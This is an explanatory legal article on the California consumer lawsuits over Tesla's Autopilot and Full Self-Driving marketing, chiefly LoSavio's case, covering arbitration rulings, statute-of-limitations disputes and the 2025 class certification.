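# Consumer class actions over Tesla's Full Self-Driving marketing, including LoSavio v. Tesla

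## What Tesla told buyers and the lawsuits of September 2022

Buyers of Tesla cars in California are suing the company for telling them that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves and would soon do so. On October 16, 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order that had let one of them, Thomas LoSavio, sue on behalf of thousands of others, without ruling on the merits, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers have since asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The case is still pending, and no court has yet decided in it whether Tesla's statements were false or deceptive.

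### The products and how Tesla sells them

Autopilot, Tesla's basic system, steers and maintains speed while the driver supervises. Tesla began fitting the hardware for it to the Model S in 2014 and switched it on with a software release in October 2015. It combined two older ideas from other carmakers, cruise control that slows for the car ahead and steering that holds the lane. After an early investigation, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described Autopilot as a driver-assistance system requiring "the continual and full attention of the driver".

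On October 19, 2016, Tesla announced that every new car would carry its second generation of equipment, Hardware 2 (HW2), with eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. Buyers could add Enhanced Autopilot (EAP) for $5,000 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) for another $3,000. The *Class Action Complaint* (2022), by one buyer's lawyers at Bottini & Bottini, says the FSD payment bought "the right to activate" a capability that Tesla had promised but not yet released.

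In *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed what the packages came to include. EAP covers automatic parking, Summon (which moves a parked car without a driver in it) and motorway navigation. FSD includes all of these features, and it also recognizes stop signs and traffic lights and steers on city streets. Tesla sold EAP on its own until early 2019 and again from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024; at other times, buyers could get those features only as part of FSD. The court redacted the range of prices from the public version of the order. Tushnet (2025), a law professor, called this redaction of historical fact "bizarre" in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*.

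Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a professional body. At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 car helps with speed or lane-keeping, and a Level 2 car handles several such tasks at once while the human supervises constantly and still counts as the driver. From Level 3 the system drives, though at Level 3 the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) began the first of the 2022 suits. Autopilot, EAP and FSD had never gone beyond Level 2 by then, and FSD in customers' cars still requires a supervising driver.

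How Tesla sells its cars matters to the case because the plaintiffs have to show that buyers saw the statements they complain of. Tesla has no independent dealers. It sells and leases new cars only through its website and its own stores. The company does not run television or magazine advertisements, but relies on its website, backed by YouTube and Instagram, press conferences, sales events, newsletters and the Twitter account of its chief executive, Elon Musk.

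### The statements

Two statements remain in dispute. The first, which the court calls the Hardware Statement, is Tesla's claim that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The second, the Cross-Country Statement, is Musk's claim that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States.

In January 2016, before HW2 existed, Musk tweeted that in two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York. At the press conference on October 19, he told reporters, "All cars exiting the factory have hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy." He also said he felt "pretty good" about demonstrating a drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square "by the end of next year without the need for a single touch".

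Tesla published a blog post the same day titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". The company wrote that every vehicle from its factory would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". It put nearly the same sentence on the Autopilot page of its website, which dates from October 20, 2016, and at various times on the Model S and Model X pages. The sentence stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024.

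The blog post came with a video of a Tesla driving itself, which opens with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The plaintiffs allege, based on press interviews with Tesla staff, that engineers had mapped the route in advance with software unavailable to customers, that they ran the route repeatedly to get usable film, and that the car hit a fence along the way. Tesla still had the video on its site in August 2025.

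In November 2016 Tesla repeated the hardware claim in a newsletter to owners and prospective buyers: "All Tesla vehicles produced in our factory now have full self-driving hardware". From about 2017 to 2019 it went further on its FSD web page, promising "full self-driving in almost all circumstances" and trips on which the person in the driver's seat would have nothing to do. Tesla also warned on its site that the packages were for "a fully attentive driver" and did not make the car autonomous. Simon, writing for the *University of Miami Law Review* soon after the first 2022 suit, expected the outcome to depend on whether such disclaimers kept the bolder statements from being misleading.

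Musk kept moving the date of the coast-to-coast trip. On May 21, 2017, he told a Twitter user who asked about the demonstration, "Still on for end of year. Just software limited." He added that any car with HW2 would be able to do it. On May 9, 2019, he wrote that Tesla could have "gamed" such a trip the year before, but that when it made the trip in 2019 "everyone with Tesla Full Self-Driving will be able to do it too". Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to deliver this.

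The later rulings depend on the difference between the two claims. A claim about hardware already in the car is a claim of present fact, true or false on the day of sale. But a forecast about next year's software is not a lie merely because it fails to come true; a buyer has to show that the forecaster disbelieved it or had no reasonable ground for it. In practice, the Hardware Statement is also partly a forecast, because nobody can conclusively prove that a set of cameras and a computer are enough for full self-driving until somebody has written software that drives with them. Musk's "just software limited" tweet combined the two claims. Tesla has since changed the equipment, to Hardware 3 (HW3) and then Hardware 4 (HW4), and Musk has conceded that FSD buyers with HW3 will need a new computer.

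### The first suit, over late features

Buyers first sued Tesla over delays. Tesla had told EAP customers to expect the software in December 2016, subject to regulatory approval. Cars delivered that month had no working EAP features and lacked safety features that Tesla had advertised as standard. Dean Sheikh, one of the owners, complained that Tesla had promised "auto-driving nirvana" while the new cars lacked basic functions that older ones had, Courthouse News reported. He and other buyers from several states sued on April 19, 2017.

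Tesla began sending the features to cars in January 2017. It had substantially completed the safety set by May and EAP by September, and each release weakened the plaintiffs' case. The parties agreed on the outline of a deal with a mediator's help that November. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2018), Tesla denied all wrongdoing, agreed to pay $5,415,280 and reaffirmed its commitment to release any missing EAP features. The money was for US residents who had bought EAP with an HW2 Model S or Model X delivered by September 30, 2017. Each buyer's share depended on what Tesla was saying about EAP at the time of purchase, what it had released since, and how many months the buyer had had the car.

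Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved these terms on November 2, 2018, in her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. The class had 32,410 members, and the highest payment was $280. The order gives the lowest payment as $25 in one passage and $20 in another; Electrek's *Tesla agrees to partially reimburse people who bought Autopilot 2.0* also gives $20. After the lawyers' fees and costs, capped at $976,000, and $4,800 for each of the five named plaintiffs, the fund averaged about $136 per class member, less than 3% of the price of the package. One owner objected that Tesla should pay nothing, since he had understood that the features would take time. Buyers could evidently read the same sales page and expect different things, a problem that returned on a larger scale in the FSD litigation.

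The settlement defined its class by Enhanced Autopilot (EAP), and its payment formula did not account for Tesla's promises about Full Self-Driving (FSD). Every update weakened the EAP plaintiffs' case, but FSD buyers had more grounds for complaint with each year that passed without a self-driving car.

### The suits of September 2022

Briggs Matsko, of Rancho Murieta, California, sued on September 14, 2022. He had paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot (EAP) with a new 2018 Model X, and said he had believed Tesla would soon make the car fully self-driving. Dominick Battiato sued the next day. He owned a 2021 Model 3 and a 2022 Model Y, and said both had braked suddenly without cause. Christopher Mallow, Brenda Broussard and LoSavio filed their own suits that month.

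The Matsko and Battiato complaints share whole paragraphs, including their evidence that Tesla knew its marketing was misleading. Sterling Anderson, who ran the Autopilot programme in 2016, had reportedly told the sales and marketing teams not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving". Asked how Tesla could brand it Full Self-Driving, he replied, "This was Elon's decision." Tesla's own lawyers had written to California regulators that drivers of FSD cars still had to steer, brake and accelerate as needed. The plaintiffs took all this from newspaper reports and released emails, and no jury has heard it. When the plaintiffs sued, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had already brought a separate case over the same marketing.

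The court combined the suits into one, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, and the plaintiffs filed a single amended complaint on October 28, 2022, according to the cover of Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022). Matsko, whose case had come first, was no longer a plaintiff. A fifth buyer, Jazmin Imaguchi, joined Battiato, Mallow, Broussard and LoSavio. The five had bought their cars between January 2017 and May 2022, and all but one had paid for an optional package, according to Judge Haywood Gilliam's *Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration, Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

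Each plaintiff wanted to represent a class. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of a group with the same grievance, and the result binds everyone in the group who has not opted out. Few people would hire lawyers and expert witnesses to recover $5,000 or $8,000, but thousands of such claims together can cover the cost. A judge must first certify the class by finding that its members are numerous and share questions of law or fact, that the representative's claim is typical of theirs, and that the representative will protect their interests. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh those that differ from member to member, a requirement called predominance. Matsko and Battiato each estimated that their proposed class had hundreds of thousands of members.

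Three California statutes support the consumer claims. The False Advertising Law (FAL) forbids untrue or misleading advertising. The Consumer Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices in sales to consumers, such as claiming that goods have qualities they lack. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the broadest of the three, covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. For the claims here, courts applying any of these statutes ask whether a reasonable consumer would be misled about something that matters to the purchase, regardless of Tesla's state of mind. Fraud, by contrast, requires that Tesla knew a statement was false. For negligent misrepresentation, it is enough that Tesla had no reasonable grounds for believing what it said.

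The plaintiffs added claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of warranty, the last partly under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act. They sought refunds, damages, including punitive damages, and an order stopping the marketing. Their lawyers described several fatal crashes, but the suits are about what buyers paid. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, recommends this kind of claim against carmakers that overstate what their systems can do. She argues that the sums, though small compared with a wrongful-death verdict, can make a manufacturer consider the cost of a defect before anybody is hurt.

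LoSavio, who later became the main plaintiff, says he saw the Hardware Statement on Tesla's website in October 2016 and again in the November newsletter. He spent "considerable time exploring the Tesla website" before he bought. He had also read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, so he assumed he would get the software in a year or two. In early 2017 he paid $5,000 for EAP and $3,000 for FSD on a new Model S.

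LoSavio says he discovered the alleged fraud in April 2022, five months before he sued. By then he had owned the packages for about five years, longer than the normal time limit for such claims, so he relies on the rule that the limit starts running only when a buyer discovers the deception or reasonably should have. According to Tesla's records, he was the only one of the five plaintiffs who had opted out of the company's arbitration clause.

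## Arbitration and the first rulings on the claims, 2023 and 2024

On November 28, 2022, Tesla asked the court to send four of the five plaintiffs in the combined suit, Broussard, Battiato, Mallow and Imaguchi, to private arbitration and to dismiss the claims of the fifth, LoSavio. Judge Haywood Gilliam of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted both requests on September 30, 2023, but allowed LoSavio to file a new complaint. In May 2024, another judge let much of that complaint go forward.

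### The arbitration clause

In arbitration, a private decision-maker, rather than a judge or jury, decides a dispute. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts must enforce a valid written agreement to arbitrate. Gilliam therefore considered only whether the four buyers had agreed to arbitrate their claims that Tesla had misled them, not whether those claims were true.

A Tesla customer who orders online picks a car, enters payment details and then clicks a "Place Order" button. A line above the button begins "By placing this order, I agree to" and ends with the name of the order agreement for the Model 3 or Model Y. The name is a blue link to a three- or four-page contract with the arbitration clause in its own box, but customers can place the order without opening the link.

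Under the arbitration clause, a single arbitrator decides any dispute between the buyer and Tesla, following the consumer rules of the American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations. The clause covers "claims related to statements about our products", even those that arose before the buyer signed. The arbitrator may hear only the buyer's own claim, and the buyer gives up the right to lead or join a class action. But a buyer may take an individual dispute to small claims court instead, or refuse arbitration by sending Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing.

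The four plaintiffs first argued that Tesla had not proved what they saw when they ordered. They cited a Kansas case in which buyers had ordered their Teslas by phone, and Tesla could produce only an unsigned, undated agreement. Gilliam found the comparison weak because Tesla had kept copies of its old web pages and produced the order screen in use on each plaintiff's purchase date (for Imaguchi, the code that generated it), and none of the four denied having seen the screen.

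The plaintiffs also argued that the line above the button was too small and that the link should have been underlined. A website can bind users to terms they never read, but only if it gives reasonable notice that the terms exist and that a click means consent. The plaintiffs relied on *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network*, a 2022 decision in which the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause. The web page in *Berman* had bright graphics and a large green "continue" button, with the link to the terms in tiny gray type that hardly looked like a link. Tesla's screen was plain, with the line in the same size as the other text, the link in the usual blue, and little else in color. Gilliam held that buyers had notice and had agreed by pressing the button.

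The plaintiffs did win one point, that the court should decide whether the clause was enforceable. Tesla wanted the arbitrator to decide, because the AAA rules give arbitrators that power. But the clause also provides for what happens if "a court or arbitrator" finds part of it unenforceable, and Tesla could not explain how to reconcile the two provisions. Gilliam concluded that the parties had not clearly agreed to leave the question to an arbitrator, so he decided it himself.

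The victory did not help the plaintiffs. California courts refuse to enforce a contract as unconscionable if the weaker party had no fair chance to understand or resist it and its terms are unreasonably one-sided. Both defects must be present, but the stronger one is, the weaker the other can be. The plaintiffs complained of small print and said Tesla had not given them the AAA rules. Gilliam called their arguments "cursory" and replied that the clause was in the same type as the rest of a short contract, explained in plain words what arbitration meant, and told buyers where to find the rules. Buyers could also opt out.

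The plaintiffs' last argument concerned public injunctions, which are orders that protect the public from an unlawful practice. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a company's contract must leave customers a way to seek such an order, either in court or in arbitration. The plaintiffs read the decision as keeping these claims out of arbitration altogether. Gilliam followed the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading, under which an arbitration clause is valid if the customer can still ask the arbitrator for the injunction. The plaintiffs might have argued that Tesla's clause took this right away, because it forbids the arbitrator to hear requests for relief on behalf of other buyers. They did not, and Gilliam saw no sign of such a waiver.

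The judge put the claims of all four buyers on hold without dismissing them and ordered the parties to report on the arbitrations every 120 days. Briggs Matsko was not among the buyers sent to arbitration, although some accounts list him. He had left the suit before Tesla filed its motion, and the order does not name him. The mistake probably comes from the case's title on the court docket, which remained *Matsko v. Tesla*.

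### Why LoSavio stayed in court

The arbitration clause did not bind LoSavio, but the filings conflict on why. Tesla called him "the one plaintiff who opted out of arbitration". Gilliam repeated this, citing Tesla's motion and paragraphs of a sworn declaration filed with it. But Tesla cited those paragraphs in its motion as evidence about the other four plaintiffs' orders.

LoSavio bought his car in January 2017. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified classes in 2025, it put California buyers who paid for FSD between October 20, 2016, and May 19, 2017, into a "Pre-Arbitration" class, separate from later buyers who had opted out of arbitration. Given those dates, LoSavio probably had no arbitration clause to refuse, so saying he "opted out" was imprecise, although he may still have sent Tesla a letter opting out. Either way, he had not agreed to arbitrate.

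### Tesla's defences

In LoSavio's case, Tesla had to address the claims themselves. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A plaintiff alleging fraud must also identify the statement, say when he saw it, and explain why it was false.

In its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2023), Tesla argued that it had never told anyone the cars were already autonomous, and listed warnings on its website, in owner's manuals and on the car's screen. Before using FSD Beta, the test version of FSD, drivers had to press a button confirming that it "does not make my car autonomous". Tesla had also warned the first users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In the brief, Tesla called its cars "self-driving, but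 not autonomous", meaning that they steer, brake and turn by themselves, but a person must watch them.

That distinction is hard to reconcile with what Musk said in October 2016, when he described the new hardware in terms of "Level 5 Autonomy". Many of the warnings also came too late to inform LoSavio's purchase, since Tesla released FSD Beta only in 2020. The plaintiffs also said Tesla had led them to expect a car that could drive itself either at once or "within a reasonably short period thereafter", and a warning to keep one's hands on the wheel now does not contradict a promise that the car will drive itself later.

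Tesla also defended the promise about next year by arguing that it had always made full autonomy conditional on testing its software and getting regulators' approval. Its website said it was "not possible to know exactly when" each feature would arrive. In the October 2016 call with reporters, Musk had said that approval was not within Tesla's control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs later produced evidence that Tesla had not applied to California for approval to deploy a car that drives itself (Level 3 or above). If so, regulators were not holding the cars back in that state, and buyers who read the disclaimer could have misunderstood the cause of the delay.

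Tesla also argued that "[m]ere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", and pointed to its continuing software updates as proof that it was working toward the goal. It cited *Young v. Tesla*, in which a federal court in New Mexico had found similar statements too qualified to count as the absolute promise the buyer claimed. The principle is a serious obstacle to any claim based on Musk's forecasts alone, but not to one about hardware already in the car. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had known better, citing reported warnings from its own engineers.

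Two other defences depended on the same dispute. Tesla said LoSavio had not identified which statements he read before buying. It also invoked a rule that a buyer who has lost only money must normally sue under the contract rather than bring claims such as fraud or negligence. The rule has an exception for affirmative misrepresentations, so Tesla again needed the court to find that LoSavio had alleged none.

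### The time limits and the injunction

Tesla's best argument in 2023 was that LoSavio had sued too late. The time limits for his claims ranged from two years for negligence to four for warranty and the Unfair Competition Law, and he had waited more than five. Tesla said he knew in January 2017 that the car could not drive itself. Even if he had relied on Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017, he should have noticed that December that the drive had not happened. A three-year limit starting then would have expired in December 2020.

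LoSavio gave several reasons why the statute of limitations should not bar his claims. He relied mainly on the continuing violation doctrine, under which a series of wrongs can count as one and the time limit runs from the last of them. He said Tesla had kept telling the public that self-driving was imminent. Gilliam doubted that the doctrine applied to false advertising. Courts that had considered it for such claims had required repeated purchases, such as those of a customer who bought coconut oil about once a month for five years, relying on the label each time. LoSavio bought only one car and "could ascertain the limitations" of the system whenever he drove it.

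LoSavio also argued that Tesla had concealed the truth or had lulled him into waiting. To rely on concealment, he had to say in his complaint when and how he discovered the fraud and why he could not have discovered it sooner, but he did not. He also did not allege that he had seen Tesla's later statements or that they had kept him from suing. Gilliam dismissed all his claims as too late. He doubted that LoSavio could fix them but gave him 21 days to try, "out of an abundance of caution". Gilliam (2023), in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*, later extended the deadline to October 30.

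The same order disposed of the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order before trial. In March 2023, six months after suing, they had asked Gilliam to make Tesla stop marketing its cars as self-driving, switch off FSD Beta and stop selling it, and tell all its customers that the court had found the marketing inaccurate. They warned that deaths and serious injuries were "virtually certain" otherwise, and cited a recall that February of 362,758 cars with the software.

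Tesla replied that the recall had required only a software update, and that people who feared imminent deaths would not have waited six months. It said that the plaintiffs had sued over overpayment, and that the dangers they described were to other people. It added that an order dictating what it could and must say would violate its right to free speech. On safety, Tesla said that cars using FSD Beta had one-fifth as many crashes with airbag deployment as the average American car in 2022. The comparison is rough because FSD Beta went first to drivers Tesla had chosen for careful driving, and the average car is older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features.

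Gilliam denied the injunction because none of the five plaintiffs had a live claim before him to support it. Four had to go to arbitration, and the fifth had sued too late. His order therefore contains no finding on whether FSD was safe or whether its name was misleading.

### Judge Lin's ruling of May 2024

LoSavio filed his new complaint, and Tesla again moved to dismiss. In January 2024 Tesla told the court that his case was "on its last legs", Quartz reported. By then Judge Rita Lin had taken over from Gilliam. On May 15, 2024, she dismissed some claims and allowed the rest to proceed.

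The express and implied warranty claims both failed, as Daily Journal's *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024) reported. The facts had never supported them well. An express warranty is a written promise about the product, and Tesla had argued that it must be part of the sale contract, which would exclude tweets and interviews. LoSavio had also never brought the car in for repair. The implied warranty promises only that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, which for a car is transportation. LoSavio's car did not drive itself, despite the $8,000 extra he had paid, but he had continued to drive it.

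Lin let the fraud and negligence claims and those under California's three consumer statutes proceed, but only so far as they rested on the Hardware Statement or the Cross-Country Statement. If Tesla meant in the Hardware Statement that the equipment was enough for "high or full automation", she wrote, the complaint "plainly alleges sufficient falsity", according to Transport Topics' *Judge: Tesla Must Face Suit Alleging Buyers Were Misled*. She also found that LoSavio had now described "plausibly and with sufficient detail" how he relied on Tesla's statements before buying, as quoted in *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Makes Headway in Court*. This answered Tesla's objection that he had not said what he read.

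Lin rejected Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself as a separate ground for the suit. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later recalled, Lin reasoned that the car was in fact driving itself, however badly it had allegedly performed, and that the video contained no promise tied to a particular date. LoSavio could no longer sue over Tesla's general optimism and would have to prove that at least one of two specific claims was false or misleading.

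Lin reached the opposite conclusion from Gilliam on the time limits, largely because LoSavio had added the missing allegation about when he made his discovery. He now dated it to April 2022, when Tesla allegedly declined to update his car's cameras. Until then, a buyer could have blamed the delay on unfinished software, as Musk had. A refusal to replace the cameras raised the possibility that the hardware had never been good enough.

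Musk's later statements also counted for more this time. LoSavio already owned his car when Musk made them, so they could not have persuaded him to buy it, but they could help explain why he waited to sue. *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Makes Headway in Court* quotes Lin as writing that Tesla "did not recite the same lie time and time again" but allegedly lied about its progress "incrementally and with increasing specificity". One of her examples was Musk's alleged remark in April 2017 that within about two years people would be able to sleep in the driver's seat of a moving car. A buyer who hears each year that the car is nearly ready has some reason not to sue, and it would be odd if the seller could then hold the delay against him. But LoSavio had kept driving a car that plainly did not do what he had paid for, and Lin did not rule that he had sued in time. She left him two theories to prove: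 that he could not reasonably have discovered the deception earlier, and that Tesla's own conduct had kept him from suing.

Lin also allowed LoSavio to answer Tesla's argument that he could not seek an injunction because he did not plan to buy from the company again. He filed a third amended complaint on June 5, 2024. Lin had not ruled on the merits, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024) noted, but her decision allowed both sides to gather evidence.

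LoSavio was now the only plaintiff in court. According to Carrier Management (2024), he sought unspecified damages for people who had bought or leased Teslas with Autopilot, Enhanced Autopilot or FSD since 2016. Buyers who had accepted the arbitration clause and not opted out within the 30 days could not count on his suit to get their money back. Under the clause as Gilliam quoted it, a buyer must first write to Tesla and allow 60 days for a settlement. Tesla then pays all the AAA's fees, and the hearing takes place in the buyer's own city or county. These are decent terms for somebody who wants a few thousand dollars back, but each buyer has to prove the case alone, including what Tesla knew about its hardware. The arbitrator cannot combine buyers' claims unless Tesla agrees.

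## The August 2025 order certifying classes of California buyers

On May 6, 2025, LoSavio asked Judge Lin to let him sue on behalf of other California buyers. She agreed on August 18, but for fewer buyers than he wanted and on only one of the two statements he challenged (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The hardest question was how many FSD buyers had seen Tesla's claim that its cars already had the hardware to drive themselves.

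### The tests of Rule 23

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, every class in federal court must meet four requirements: numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. Courts in the Ninth Circuit routinely accept 40 members as numerous enough. One significant shared question is enough for commonality if its answer would help resolve all the claims. The adequacy requirement applies to both the class representative and the representative's lawyers.

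A class seeking money must also show predominance, meaning that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones, and superiority, meaning that a class action would resolve the dispute better than the alternatives. A class seeking an injunction must instead show that the defendant's conduct applied to its members generally, so that a single order would help them all. LoSavio asked for both kinds of class.

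Tesla did not contest numerosity or superiority, and its only objection to LoSavio himself was that he might have sued too late. The main dispute was over predominance, which a judge decides by considering what evidence would prove each element of each claim. One trial can settle whether Tesla's cameras and computers were good enough for self-driving if the evidence is the same for every owner, but finding out what each owner had read before paying might require thousands of small hearings.

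The Ninth Circuit's *Lytle v. Nutramax Laboratories, Inc.* (2024) explains that a gap in the proof that would defeat every member's claim is a reason to rule against the whole class later, not to refuse certification. Lin could therefore certify classes without deciding whether Tesla had misled anybody.

### Two ways to show that a statement reached everyone

A buyer who says a false statement cost him money normally has to show that he relied on it. California law lets a judge infer reliance for a whole class if the seller made material misrepresentations to every class member. A statement is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding whether to buy. The seller can rebut the inference by showing that the statement's importance varied from buyer to buyer. Lin applied this rule to LoSavio's claims under the three consumer statutes and for fraud and negligent misrepresentation.

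The inference of reliance works only if the statement reached the class, so LoSavio had to prove class-wide exposure. Courts had accepted two main ways of doing so.

*Lytle* concerned the label on Cosequin, a joint supplement for dogs, which allegedly promised healthier joints. Nutramax, the manufacturer, argued that veterinarians often recommended the product and that about half the buyers in a survey had chosen it before they reached a store or website. The Ninth Circuit upheld the class, reasoning that the label only had to be a substantial factor in the purchase and that it was hard to see why else anyone would buy a joint supplement.

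The other is a massive advertising campaign. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a suit over cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not identify the particular advertisements they relied on if they had been exposed to the core deceptive message. The Ninth Circuit limited this rule in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012). Honda had sold a collision-braking system for the Acura RL as part of a $4,000 technology package. Owners complained that the company had not warned them of the system's limits, for instance that it shut off in bad weather (Tushnet, *Mazza v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*, 2012).

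Honda had used brochures, television and magazines, but the majority thought the advertising so limited that many buyers had probably never seen it. They held that without a massive campaign, a class must include only people who saw the advertisements. *Putting the Brakes on National Class Actions* (2012) called the decision a substantial limit on *Tobacco II*. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that Honda had spread its message widely and that the court should not focus on who had seen which advertisement.

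*Mazza* was an awkward precedent for LoSavio because it also concerned an expensive optional package of driver-assistance features, and Honda had advertised more than Tesla through conventional channels.

### The Autopilot page

Lin treated Tesla's lack of conventional advertising as a point in LoSavio's favor. She found that the Hardware Statement had appeared on the Autopilot page, on other pages of Tesla's website, and in Musk's press conference, the blog post, the newsletter and a May 2017 earnings call. For a traditional carmaker, she wrote, these "may not ordinarily be enough". But because Tesla sells only directly to customers, people considering an expensive package were "highly likely" to visit its website, where they could also order FSD. The Autopilot page was the main source of detailed information about the packages and typically the only written one. Lin concluded that "almost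 all consumers spending thousands of dollars on the packages" would have read Tesla's description first.

Lin conceded that buyers did not have to visit the Autopilot page before ordering. Her comparison with labels is weakest here, because a label is on the package itself, while an FSD customer could have ordered without seeing the page, perhaps after talking to a salesperson or riding in a friend's car. She answered that shoppers do not always read labels either, and that courts infer exposure because shoppers are very likely to read them. The comparison therefore depends on how likely FSD buyers were to open the page, which nobody had measured.

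Tesla tried to show that few people had opened the Autopilot page. According to its traffic records, more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only around 14,000 of them, or about one in 800, went to that page. About 1,000 visited the blog post. Lin replied that most visitors to Tesla's site had not come to buy FSD, so the figures had little bearing on how many FSD buyers had seen the page. The records also left out the Model S and Model X pages and anyone using an ad blocker.

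Lin was right that Tesla had compared the page's readers with the wrong group. But LoSavio had the burden of proof, and she cited no survey or sales data from his side showing what share of FSD buyers had read the page. There was no traffic evidence for the earliest buyers. Tesla's table began in January 2017 and had no figures for the Autopilot page until after November of that year, when all the members of the larger class had already bought their packages.

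Lin also drew some support from *Tobacco II*, reasoning that news articles, YouTube videos and word of mouth would have reinforced Tesla's "core message" that full self-driving was coming soon, even where they did not repeat the Hardware Statement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with her May 2024 ruling, which limited the case to two specific statements and excluded Tesla's general optimism. She also cited Gerald Goldhaber, LoSavio's marketing expert, who said Tesla had spread the Hardware Statement consistently through all its channels.

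Lin's finding ultimately depended on Tesla's website. In a footnote, she wrote that the other channels were not enough for any period when the statement was missing from the site, and she set the class dates accordingly. The damages classes therefore depended on the inference about the website. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the appeals panel later rejected that inference for lack of proof that all class members had seen the statement.

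Lin had distinguished *Mazza* by noting that Honda's campaign was fairly short and missed much of the proposed class, whereas the Hardware Statement was on Tesla's site for almost eight years. She also distinguished a case about Ford's MyFord Touch system, in which the plaintiffs had not alleged how long the claims were on Ford's website or shown that buyers mainly went there for information. Both distinctions are fair, but the length of time helps LoSavio only if buyers were visiting the page.

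Tesla's wording also varied slightly across pages and years, but this is unlikely to matter much. In January 2026, in a case about sustainability claims on Nestlé's labels, the Ninth Circuit (2026) repeated that such variations "are not necessarily fatal to class certification".

### What Lin left out

The Cross-Country Statement failed the exposure test. LoSavio could show only four times that Musk had made it, at the October 2016 press conference and in three tweets. The 2017 tweet drew about 300 engagements, such as likes and replies. Lin gave the 2019 tweet's total as about 2,000 in one passage and 2,300 in another, and LoSavio gave no figure for the January 2016 tweet. Musk's account had more than 200 million followers when the order was issued, and Tushnet called the contrast "embarrassing".

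Engagements are a poor measure of readership, because most people who read a tweet do not respond to it, and newspapers may have carried Musk's forecasts much further than Twitter did. But LoSavio had to prove that wider reach, and Goldhaber gave no figures for views or press coverage when he called the statement widespread. Lin called that opinion conclusory. More important, she found no evidence that the prediction ever appeared on Tesla's website, where customers researching FSD would have seen it. The 2016 video on the site did not contain it.

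Lin had a different reason for excluding people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot (EAP). They might well have read the Hardware Statement, since the Autopilot page covered their package too, but Lin saw no proof that it mattered to them. EAP offers separate features, such as automatic parking, that do not require a car capable of driving itself. Goldhaber had treated the two packages together and had not explained why a promise of full self-driving would sway buyers who had declined to pay for it. They may have hoped to add FSD later, but he did not argue this.

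### Importance, falsity and money

For FSD buyers, Lin accepted that the Hardware Statement was material. Goldhaber reasoned that the promise was clear, central to the product and from a credible source, and that Tesla repeated it through several channels. Goldhaber had not surveyed any consumers, but Lin held that his review of the marketing and 47 years of experience were enough at this stage. The evidence in *Lytle* was stronger because the defendant's own survey showed that nearly everybody bought the supplement for their dog's joints. Still, a buyer who pays thousands of dollars for a feature called Full Self-Driving presumably cares whether the car can ever drive itself.

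Tesla had objected that there was no common proof of materiality, Stempel reported for Reuters. It again cited its warnings to drivers and its notice about regulatory approval. Lin replied that the warnings described only the car's current abilities, and that a buyer could believe both that the car had the necessary hardware and that Tesla would switch the feature on only after regulators approved it. A handful of customers had testified that they took the claim for "mere puffery", but this did not change the result because the test is how a reasonable consumer would see the claim.

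Tesla also argued that the truth of the statement varied from car to car, because it had changed the computer and cameras over the years. LoSavio's engineering expert, Vince Socci, replied that no version's sensors worked properly in bad weather. Lin concluded that one body of evidence could show whether the cars lacked necessary sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. She added that Tesla had never demonstrated a long autonomous drive with any of its cars and had not obtained the certifications required to test driverless cars in California. Tesla had offered no expert to contradict Socci on whether the evidence was common to all the cars.

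A jury could still find that the newest hardware was good enough and the oldest was not. That finding would probably not stop the case from proceeding as a class action, because *Lytle* allows a class in which an identifiable group turns out to have no claim. The finding would also affect few people, because most class members bought their cars within seven months of the launch of Hardware 2 (HW2).

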